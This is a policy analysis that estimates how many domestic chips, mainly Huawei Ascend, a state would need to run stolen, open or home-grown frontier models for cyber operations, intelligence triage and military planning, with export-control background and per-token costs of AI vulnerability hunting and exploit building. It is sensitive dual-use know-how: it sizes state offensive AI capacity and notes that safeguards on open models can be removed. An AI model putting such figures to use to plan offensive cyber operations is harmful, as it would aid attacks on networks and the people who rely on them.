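# How many domestic chips a state needs to run a frontier AI model for intelligence and military work

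## The question and the background it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Anyone who has its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, and enough suitable chips can run it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to such chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to "develop and deploy frontier AI models" for military and civilian ends. But developing a model and deploying it require very different numbers of chips. If a state already has the weights, do limits on its chip supply still stop it from using the model for intelligence and military work?

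The number of chips a state needs depends on how much work it wants from the model. In cyber operations, the model searches software for flaws and helps break into networks. In intelligence triage, it reads collected material, such as intercepted messages, and picks out what a human analyst should see. In planning support, it drafts and compares options for military staffs. These are narrow uses, meaning a limited set of high-value state tasks. Economy-wide use means serving the model to a country's consumers, firms and public services at large. An export control binds when it leaves a state with fewer or worse chips than a given use requires, so the same control can bind for a national chatbot service but not for a hacking unit. China is the main case because it is the chief target of the controls and also makes AI chips in quantity.

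### Weights, tokens and chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average somewhat less than an English word. In training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it predicts the text better. Inference is running the finished model to get output. The model first reads the whole input at once, a stage called prefill, and then writes the output token by token, a stage called decode. Both training and inference run on accelerators, processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. This report counts each finished package as one accelerator, or chip, even if it holds two pieces of silicon. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

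A common rule of thumb shows why inference takes less computation than training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and inference about two. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the rule counts only those active weights.) Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. An H100 in a well-run training job manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the developer would need about 2,900 H100s for 90 days. At the same efficiency, those chips could process about a trillion tokens a day when running the model. Generating output tokens, called decode, is less efficient than training because the chips are idle much of the time while weights load from memory. The real figure might be a tenth as high, or 100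 billion tokens a day, which is some 75 billion words. A user who needs one per cent of that output needs about one per cent of the chips.

Training also occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and those chips must communicate constantly. Inference can be divided among separate copies of the model that don't need to be connected, so an agency could put one copy in each of ten buildings.

Memory limits this saving because the chips must hold all the model's weights, including those that are inactive for a given token. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could barely hold the weights, and a working copy needs a few more for the text in progress. The minimum installation is the fewest chips whose combined memory holds one working copy.

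Inference can still take a lot of computing power in total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from the American developer of the Claude models, treats computing power as critical for both training and deployment, in "commercial and national security spheres". Anthropic wants tighter controls, and the essay doesn't estimate how many chips either sphere needs. The claim is easy to accept for commerce, since a popular service can use more chips than the training run did, but for national security it needs to be supported by an estimate of the number of chips required.

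### Three routes to the weights

A state can steal a strong model, download one that its developer has published, or build its own.

Stolen weights would be easy to carry, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a US government commission, Andrew Lohn argued that the motive for theft has grown. Lohn leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University. He said that the leading models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and that China could not try out Anthropic's new model Mythos because the company had kept it from general use. He also described the American laboratories as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. The testimony lists smuggled chips and recruited researchers among what China had already acquired, but it cites no theft of a frontier model's weights.

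A state can get a model's weights without spying if the developer publishes them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and anyone with the hardware can run them. Anthropic points out that users can also remove the safeguards built into an open model. American companies once led in both open models and closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. By April 2026, according to Lohn, they had lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies.

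Domestic development is the route that chip controls hinder from the start, because a laboratory must train a model before anyone can run it. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a developer make its own model more capable without access to the stronger model's weights. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation. Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories are close behind because of talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so its explanation deserves some caution.

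The number of chips a state needs to run a model does not depend on how it obtained the weights, though engineers may have to do extra work to adapt a stolen American model to Chinese chips.

### How far the open models trail

The route does affect the quality of the model. In April 2026, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. A month later, Anthropic estimated the gap at "at least several months" and warned that such estimates are uncertain. Both estimates compare Chinese models with American ones, but they can serve as an indirect measure of the gap between open and closed models because the best open models are Chinese. Anthropic also observed that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private. If so, published weights trail by somewhat more than half a year. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*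 (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

A six-month lag is short. Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos in April 2026, so with that lag a Chinese model of similar strength would have followed around October. Sorting intercepted messages probably does not require the newest model anyway. The lag matters more for hacking, because defenders with the better model can find and patch flaws first. But Lohn noted that patches take a long time to reach working systems, and that an attacker can study a new patch to identify the flaw it repairs, then attack systems that have not yet installed it.

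### What the export controls cover in late 2026

American export controls cover accelerators above set levels of performance, chipmaking equipment, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with the model's weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In guidance issued in May 2026, the bureau told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever those companies operate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration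 declined to enforce that rule and in November 2026 formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights.

The largest relaxation of export controls has been for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into regulation. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would deny applications to export these chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, while memory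 bandwidth directly affects how fast the chip can decode. A product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the controls on military users and uses still apply.

In April the Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of Nvidia's H200 chips. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under Chinese import licences, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting.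 Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so it was the Chinese government that kept those chips from the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in the same week. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change, and Morrison Foerster sets out the terms. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed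 countries. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance at one site or several linked ones, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk of diversion.

Congress may tighten export controls again. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. They would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad; and restrict the sale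 and servicing of chipmaking tools from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

### From tokens to chips

Whether any of this constrains an intelligence service depends first on how many tokens the service needs each day. An analyst's question may take a few thousand, while a hacking agent that works for hours and rereads its earlier output at every step may take many millions. Input and output tokens need separate counts, because processing input (prefill) takes much less chip time per token than generating output (decode).

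Then estimate how many tokens one chip produces in a day. This is its speed with the model in question, times the 86,400 seconds in a day, times utilisation, the share of its possible output that a fleet actually delivers. Utilisation falls well short of 100 per cent, since work arrives in bursts and machines break down. Division gives the number of chips:

chips needed = tokens per day ÷ (tokens per chip per second × 86,400 × utilisation)

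As a made-up example, suppose a service needs a billion output tokens a day, each chip produces 500 tokens a second, and utilisation is 30 per cent. Each chip then produces about 13 million tokens a day, so the service needs about 77 chips. If the calculated number is below the minimum installation, the state needs the minimum installation instead.

The last step is to compare the number of chips needed with the number available. Chips come from domestic factories, imports and smuggling. Chinese companies already hold many of them and have their own uses for them, so the state's share depends partly on how many it is willing to take from its own industry.

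All of these quantities are uncertain, some by a factor of ten. The uncertainty matters less when the gap between need and supply is large. If a service needs 500 chips and domestic factories deliver 500,000 a year, supply is sufficient even if either estimate is off by a factor of ten. If the service needs 100,000 chips, an error that large could mean a year's production is not enough.

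## What it takes to run a frontier model on Chinese chips

To run a frontier model on Chinese chips, a state needs enough chips to hold the model in memory and enough to handle the workload. The number needed to hold the model is simple to calculate and is usually in the tens. The number needed for the workload depends on how many tokens each chip can process per second, and published results for this differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even within one family of chips.

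### The smallest working installation

Besides the model's weights, which engineers also call parameters, the chips must hold a record of the text in progress. For every token of every open request, they store intermediate results (the key-value cache), because otherwise they would have to process the whole text again before writing the next token. So:

minimum installation = (total parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ usable memory per chip

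DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper from its Chinese developer, DeepSeek-AI. At one byte each, they take up 284 GB. Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes running a version of about 300 GB on 16 Ascend 910 devices with 64 GB each. If the software can use 92 per cent of that memory, as in Yu's budget, each device offers about 59 GB, and six could hold the weights. All sixteen offer about 940 GB, which comfortably holds the weights and leaves about 600 GB for the text being processed. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a setup guide for a popular open-source program that runs language models, specifies one server with eight 64 GB chips.

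The working memory, or cache, that a model needs depends on how many requests are open at once, how long they are and how the engineers arrange the chips. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates how many requests fit when a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters runs on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips, with about 8,000 tokens per request. There is room for about 70 requests if every chip keeps its own copy of the cache, and about 644 if the chips divide the requests among themselves. Newer models need much less cache. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger counterpart of V4-Flash, needs a tenth as much as its predecessor.

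Software takes up 8 per cent of each chip's memory. For a service with a modest number of users, a quarter of the remainder is a reasonable allowance for text in progress. That leaves 69 per cent of the chip's memory for weights, which is 44 GB on a 64 GB chip, 66 GB on a 96 GB chip and 88 GB on a 128 GB chip.

The number of bytes per parameter matters just as much. Yu also ran a version of V4-Flash that handles images, with two bytes per parameter. Its weights took up 540 GB and filled more than half the memory on each of the 16 devices. DeepSeek publishes most of V4's weights in a four-bit format, at half a byte each. The older Ascend 910 series has no hardware for DeepSeek's low-precision number formats, so operators usually convert the weights to eight-bit integers, at one byte each. The newer Ascend 950DT can use the published weights directly, and vLLM's example runs V4-Flash on just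 four 950DTs with 96 GB of memory each.

The table applies the formula to open models and a hypothetical closed one. The sizes of Kimi K3 and V4-Pro come from Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) and from *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 64 GB chips, one byte | 128 GB chips, one byte | 96 GB chips, half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
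| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 37 | 19 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 64 | 32 | 22 |
| Imaginary closed model | 10 trillion | unknown | 227 | 114 | 76 |

These numbers are close to what engineers use. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives settings for 32 devices in four groups of eight, and limits the number and length of open requests. Since servers usually hold eight chips, a buyer would round 19 up to 24. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has the same total size as V4-Pro and needs the same number of chips.

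American developers do not disclose the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders cannot check estimates. The largest open models have a few trillion parameters, and the closed ones probably have between one and ten trillion. At one byte per parameter, holding a model of that size in memory takes 12 to 114 chips with 128 GB each. Even 114 chips is less than a third of the 384 in one Huawei CloudMatrix384 system. Spares and second sites add to the total, but memory requirements alone will not raise it into the thousands.

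### Devices, dies and packages

Comparing rates across sources requires knowing what each one counts as a chip. A die is a single piece of silicon. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2024 and 2025, is a package with two dies. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with these chips, lists 128 GB of memory and 3.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth per package, and 64 GB and 1.6 terabytes a second per die. Several papers call the 910C simply the "Ascend 910". The older 910B has one die and 64 GB.

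Software often treats each die as a separate device. For this reason, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide for the open-source serving program SGLang, tells users of 910C-class servers to enter twice the number of cards. Yu describes a single server with sixteen 64 GB accelerators, but these may have been eight packages with two dies each. vLLM lists Huawei servers with eight 64 GB chips or eight 128 GB chips, and the second kind would appear in software as sixteen 64 GB devices. Memory per unit is the easiest clue to what was counted, since 64 GB usually means a 910B or half of a 910C.

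Sources also differ on the 950DT's memory. vLLM describes servers with 96 GB per chip, while Cunningham gives 112 to 144 GB for the 950 series. The lower figure is safer for the memory calculation.

### Why output per chip varies

The chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, because each weight the chip loads from memory serves thousands of input tokens at once. In decode, the chip has to load weights and cached text again for every step, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

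V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. At one byte each, the chips must read 49 GB from memory to generate each token for a single request. A 910C can read 3,200 GB a second, so a single request can generate at most 65 tokens a second per 910C used, and fewer in practice.

Operators get far more by batching, which means handling many requests in the same step so that they share the loaded weights. The gain comes slowly for models like these. They split most of their weights into "experts", and each token passes through only a few. Two requests usually need different experts, so at first they share little. Liu gives the expected fraction of experts that a batch of B requests uses, when each token picks k of E experts at random:

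fraction used = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

In a model with 256 experts that uses 8 per token, a single request uses 3 per cent of the experts and 64 simultaneous requests use 87 per cent. Going from one request to 64 multiplies output by 64 but requires loading 28 times as many expert weights. Going from 64 to 640 multiplies output by ten and requires loading only 1.15 times as many. Reaching the lowest cost per token takes hundreds of simultaneous requests, which a national chatbot always has but a hacking unit running twenty agents does not.

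Large batches also make each reply slower, because every step takes longer when the chip handles more requests. An operator who promises fast replies must keep batches small and accept less output per chip.

### Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented rates for the 910C come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Huawei, which makes the chip, and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the CloudMatrix384's 384 chips, with 160 in one group for decode and 96 in six groups of 16 for prefill. Inputs were 4,096 tokens long, and the model ran with eight-bit integers. On 16 benchmarks, the eight-bit version scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service.

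In the headline results, each prefill chip processed 6,688 input tokens a second and each decode chip generated 1,943 output tokens a second. The output rate fell when the team required faster replies, as the table shows.

| Limit on time per output token | Requests per chip | Tokens a second for each request | Output tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
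| 30 milliseconds | 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 15 milliseconds | 8 | 67 | 538 |

Making replies a little more than three times as fast cut output by almost three quarters. Shorter texts raised output because they left room for more requests. With 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, each chip generated 2,733 tokens a second. Prefill also slowed as inputs grew longer.

The input rate of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes the work divides perfectly among the experts. Without that assumption, the rate is 5,655. The output rate depends on a technique in which the model predicts one token ahead and then checks the prediction, and the team assumed that 70 per cent of predictions would be right. These adjustments are modest, but the load is a more serious problem for anyone planning a small installation. The system handled 96 requests on each of 160 chips, so it was writing 15,360 replies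 at once, and even the fastest setting kept 1,280 requests open. Few intelligence services will have that many analysts and agents using one model at once.

### The Ascend 950 in daily service

DeepSeek has since published figures from real traffic. On 1 December 2026 it released the code that it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. The Chinese portal Phoenix carried the operating data, in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Inputs averaged 98,440 tokens, far longer than in Huawei's test. Half of all replies started within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at 137.9 tokens a second. (The headline calls this the output of a single card, but the text makes clear that it is the speed of a single reply.)

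At full load, each 950DT processed 26,030 fresh input tokens a second, or 929,600 counting cached input. An agent or a long conversation sends the earlier text again with every step, and the server can reuse the stored results instead of recomputing them. In DeepSeek's traffic, 97.2 per cent of input tokens were cached. The larger figure therefore overstates the speed at which a chip processes new documents by a factor of 36.

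Benchmarks of American chips can mislead in the same way. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip for V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output (SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*). Its figure for the B300, a newer version of that chip, is 71,955 on a coding task for agents (SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*). Repeated input probably explains most of this 45-fold gap, which is too large to come from the newer chip alone.

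DeepSeek's figures cover only two hours (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*), but they are better evidence than a laboratory test because the load came from paying customers. V4.1 Flash is a small model, though. If it has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, and throughput falls in proportion to active parameters, its 26,030 tokens a second would correspond to roughly 6,900 for a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion and 3,250 for one with K3's 104 billion.

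DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with a rival card. With few users, the 950DT generated 332 tokens a second per reply, 94 per cent of the rival's speed, according to *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网. At full throughput, it reached 33 per cent of the rival's prefill rate and 42 per cent of its decode rate. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, puts the gap at 7 per cent with eight users and 64 per cent with 256. With few users, most of the rival's extra computing power sits idle. A small service therefore loses less performance than a large one by using Huawei's chips, although it gets poor output per chip on either card.

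DeepSeek calculated revenue from its price per token, so the 950DT's lower revenue per card-hour (117.9 yuan, against 318.1 for the rival) mainly means that the card processed fewer tokens. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) instead treats the lower revenue as a sign of low cost.

### A field study with much worse results

By contrast, in July 2026 Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, used V4-Flash to grade the answers of twenty other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. Yu also ran the image-handling version of the model on a set of academic tests. Both jobs used a public adaptation of vLLM for Ascend chips.

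Getting them to work took twelve changes to that software's source code. Some faults stopped the model from starting, while others appeared only with the first real request or corrupted the output without any error message. Yu had to switch off several features that would have made the model run faster. Under sustained load, the chips repeatedly failed with memory-address errors that crashed the process, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

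Total throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed, and total output dropped. A queue that long means a stream must have carried more than one request at a time, so the limit was above four requests, but still far below Huawei's 96 per chip. Yu offers these measurements only as rough observations and expects later software to fix some of the defects. Both jobs eventually ran correctly. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that engineering work makes up most of the cost of using it.

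Part of the gap between Yu's results and Huawei's comes from differences in test conditions. Huawei chose a model its engineers had tuned the system for, gave every request the same length and kept thousands of requests open at once. Dozens of specialists wrote new low-level code for that one system. Yu used one server, public software and a model a few months old. The model's unusual design relied on the least-tested parts of that software.

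Time also matters, because software for new models improves fast. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, the Chinese software company Alauda reports a later test of the same model on sixteen 910B chips with a newer software release. The system completed 480 requests at each load level without an error, with up to 32 open at once, and throughput was still rising at 32. Two configuration changes alone raised output from 48 to 231 tokens a second: running each decode step as one precompiled sequence and letting both servers share cached text.

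AMD's chips show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports that software changes alone raised V4-Pro's output from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip in 26 days. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ran V4-Flash on eight dies of an older AMD chip. Output kept rising up to 64 simultaneous requests, reaching 1,327 tokens a second. Huang too had to repair silent errors, and an early result of 60 tokens a second turned out to be invalid. Small teams using non-Nvidia chips should therefore expect weeks of debugging, but not necessarily a ceiling as low as Yu's.

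Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, judged in October that Huawei's software was already mature. They had tested the Ascend 950PR and examined the libraries that DeepSeek had adapted for Huawei chips at the end of September. Yu had worked with an earlier release on older chips, so both judgements can be right. DeepSeek's December release should narrow the gap further, since anyone, including a government agency, may now use its production code. But that code serves DeepSeek's models, so anyone running a stolen American model with a different design could face the same difficulties as Yu for a while.

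Alauda's sixteen chips produced only 231 output tokens a second, or about 14 per chip. They were also reading long inputs of about 17,500 tokens per request, most of which were repeated. Counting only fresh text, each chip read about 320 tokens a second. For a four-bit version of the same model, Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* reports 16 to 33 output tokens a second when each copy of the model handled two requests at once. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, but it does not make a lightly loaded installation efficient.

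### Ascend chips in H100-equivalents

Huawei's paper lists results for the same model on Nvidia's H100, so 910Cs can be converted directly into H100 equivalents. In the default prefill test, the H100 processed 6,288 tokens a second and the 910C processed 5,655. In decode, the H100 generated 2,172 tokens a second and the 910C generated 1,943. By both measures, a 910C is worth about 0.9 of an H100. However, different teams ran the tests using different software, and the H100 had larger batches.

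Hardware specifications give a similar answer. The paper's efficiency figures imply that the 910C performs about 1,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which is 0.76 of the 1,979 trillion Liu lists for the H100. The 910C's memory bandwidth is 3.2 terabytes a second, or 0.96 of the H100's 3.35. For inference, it is reasonable to count a 910C as 0.8 of an H100, and a 910B, which has one die instead of two, as about 0.4.

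The 950DT is harder to convert because the published comparisons are with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng equated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators with 4,000 Blackwell chips. Cunningham checked this with a model of the hardware and found it reasonable for inference. He estimated that a GB300, one of the strongest Blackwell chips, does the inference work of 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs. The GB300 has about twice the memory bandwidth and five times the computing power of a 950DT.

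Nvidia specifies about 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second for the GB300. Applying Cunningham's ratios gives the 950DT about 4 terabytes a second and 1,000 trillion operations a second, which is 1.2 times the bandwidth of an H100 and half its computing power. The same estimate of 0.8 H100s per chip is adequate for a mixed workload, with a range from 0.5 when a service mostly processes input to 1.2 when it mostly generates output.

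These ratios don't apply to training. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascend chips, because training needs raw computing power and constant communication between chips. An official who used a training ratio to convert Huawei's production into H100s would badly underestimate how much inference that production can support.

### Planning rates for a large model

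Some estimates of demand use a much lower rate than Huawei's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, assumes 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent hour. That is 222 tokens per second, about a ninth of what Huawei measured in decode. The analysis uses this rate to convert the yearly token consumption of OpenAI's large business customers into about 41,000 H100-equivalents.

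A larger model and faster replies can explain the difference. K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as R1, and going from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token cut Huawei's rate by a factor of 3.6, which together make a factor of about ten. Idle time does not explain it, since ChinaTalk allows for that in a separate step. A rate of 222 tokens a second is therefore realistic for output from a large model with quick replies. It is too low as a rate for all tokens when most of them are input, because chips process input several times faster than they generate output and can skip most repeated text. ChinaTalk applies the rate to all tokens, so it probably overstates the number of chips needed for work that is mostly input.

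Input and output therefore need separate rates. The rates below are for one 128 GB package, such as the 910C, running a model with 1.6 to 2.8 trillion parameters on inputs of tens of thousands of tokens. They exclude repeated input, which takes little compute, and don't account for idle time.

| Tokens a second per chip | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 300 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
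| Output | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

The high rates are based on Huawei's best results with R1, scaled down because V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters to R1's 37 billion. This gives about 5,000 input tokens and 1,470 output tokens. The output rate is then cut by a third because longer texts leave room for fewer requests at once. The high rates suit a well-tuned system that has thousands of open requests and doesn't need to answer quickly.

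The central rates are for a model as large as K3 that must generate each token within 30 milliseconds. Scaling by active parameters reduces Huawei's 5,655 input tokens to about 2,000 and its 974 output tokens to about 350. Total size also affects the output rate because large batches load most of the experts, and scaling by total size gives about 230 output tokens. After allowing for long inputs, 200 is a reasonable round number, close to ChinaTalk's rate of 178 per 910C. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both figures depend on assumptions about models that nobody has publicly tested under these conditions.

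The low rates represent a small installation with public software and few users. Alauda's figures for V4-Flash on 64 GB chips, doubled for a 128 GB package, come to about 29 output tokens and 650 fresh input tokens a second. The low rates are set below that, at 20 and 300, because K3 is much larger than V4-Flash. The size of the reduction is a judgement, because Alauda's chips were handling only two requests each and could have done more.

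At the central rates, a request with 50,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 tokens of output occupies one chip for 30 seconds (25 for reading and 5 for writing), or the equivalent spread over many chips. The total is 217 seconds at the low rates and 11 at the high rates. If nine tenths of the input is repeated text, the central figure drops to 7.5 seconds. The chip then processes 6,800 tokens of input and output a second, compared with 1,700 when all the input is new. Cunningham estimates that a fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Pro has a realistic capacity of 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or about 2,200 to 3,500 a second per chip, which falls between those two rates.

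A unit that runs only a few dozen agents at once should plan on rates between the low and central ones, because it cannot fill the large batches that the high rates require.

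## How many tokens cyber operations use

Agents are well suited to finding unknown software flaws and breaking into networks. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Most of its tokens are repeated input, which takes chips little work to process. Testers usually report a single total for fresh input, repeated input and output, so anyone estimating chip needs has to separate the three.

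### Searching software for flaws

The best cost figures come from Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports what it cost to search well-known programs for flaws with Mythos Preview. In each run, one agent received a program's source code and looked for a flaw, focusing on a different file each time. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it in advance, so the relevant cost is that of the whole campaign. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

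Building an exploit (a working attack) from a flaw costs far more than a single search run. Working from already public Linux flaws, Mythos Preview built one exploit in half a day for under $1,000 and another in less than a day for under $2,000. The team had given it 40 such flaws, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The team published these two because they best showed the model's abilities, so they may well have cost more than average.

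Converting dollars into tokens requires prices and a mix of token types, because developers charge most for output, less for fresh input and least for repeated input. Carlini and colleagues give neither. This estimate assumes prices of $125 per million tokens for output, $25 for fresh input and $2.50 for repeated input, which are high prices suited to a top model with few customers. It also assumes that 93 per cent of an agent's tokens are repeated input, 5 per cent fresh input and 2 per cent output. This mix assumes less repetition than in DeepSeek's commercial traffic, because stored text may expire while an agent waits for a slow program. Under these assumptions, a million tokens costs about $6.

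The price would be $27 if no input were repeated. The opposite extreme comes from tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran on earlier and probably cheaper models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each agent was given up to 50 million tokens and that the most expensive run cost less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million.

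| Work | Reported cost | Tokens at $27 per million | Tokens at $6 | Tokens at $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search run | about $20 | 0.7 million | 3.3 million | 17 million |
| FFmpeg campaign | about $10,000 | 0.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| OpenBSD campaign | under $20,000 | 0.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 17 billion |
| First exploit | under $1,000 | 37 million | 167 million | 830 million |
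| Second exploit | under $2,000 | 74 million | 333 million | 1.7 billion |

The conversion could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. The $6 column is the most plausible because it fits the speed at which agents work. In the Chinese tests described below, an agent used 230 to 630 million tokens a day, or 115 to 315 million in half a day. The first exploit took half a day, and the $6 column's figure of 167 million tokens falls within that range. At $27, the agent would have been idle most of the time, and at $1.20, several agents would have had to work at once.

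Output tokens take the most chip time, and the dollar figures give a firmer limit on their number. At $125 per million output tokens, a $20 run can contain at most 160,000 of them, whatever the mix of token types.

Larger searches use many more tokens. Anthropic regularly tests its models with one run on each of about 7,000 starting points in a thousand open-source projects. At $20 a run, that would take 23 billion tokens. Anthropic says its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. If a campaign like the one on OpenBSD yields 40 flaws, they would have needed 250 campaigns, which averages 28 billion tokens a day over the month. The yield of 40 is a rough guess. It could be too low, because most software is easier to find flaws in than OpenBSD, or too high,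 because some of the OpenBSD flaws were probably less severe than those the partners counted.

### Breaking into networks

AISI tests how well AI models can break into simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average.

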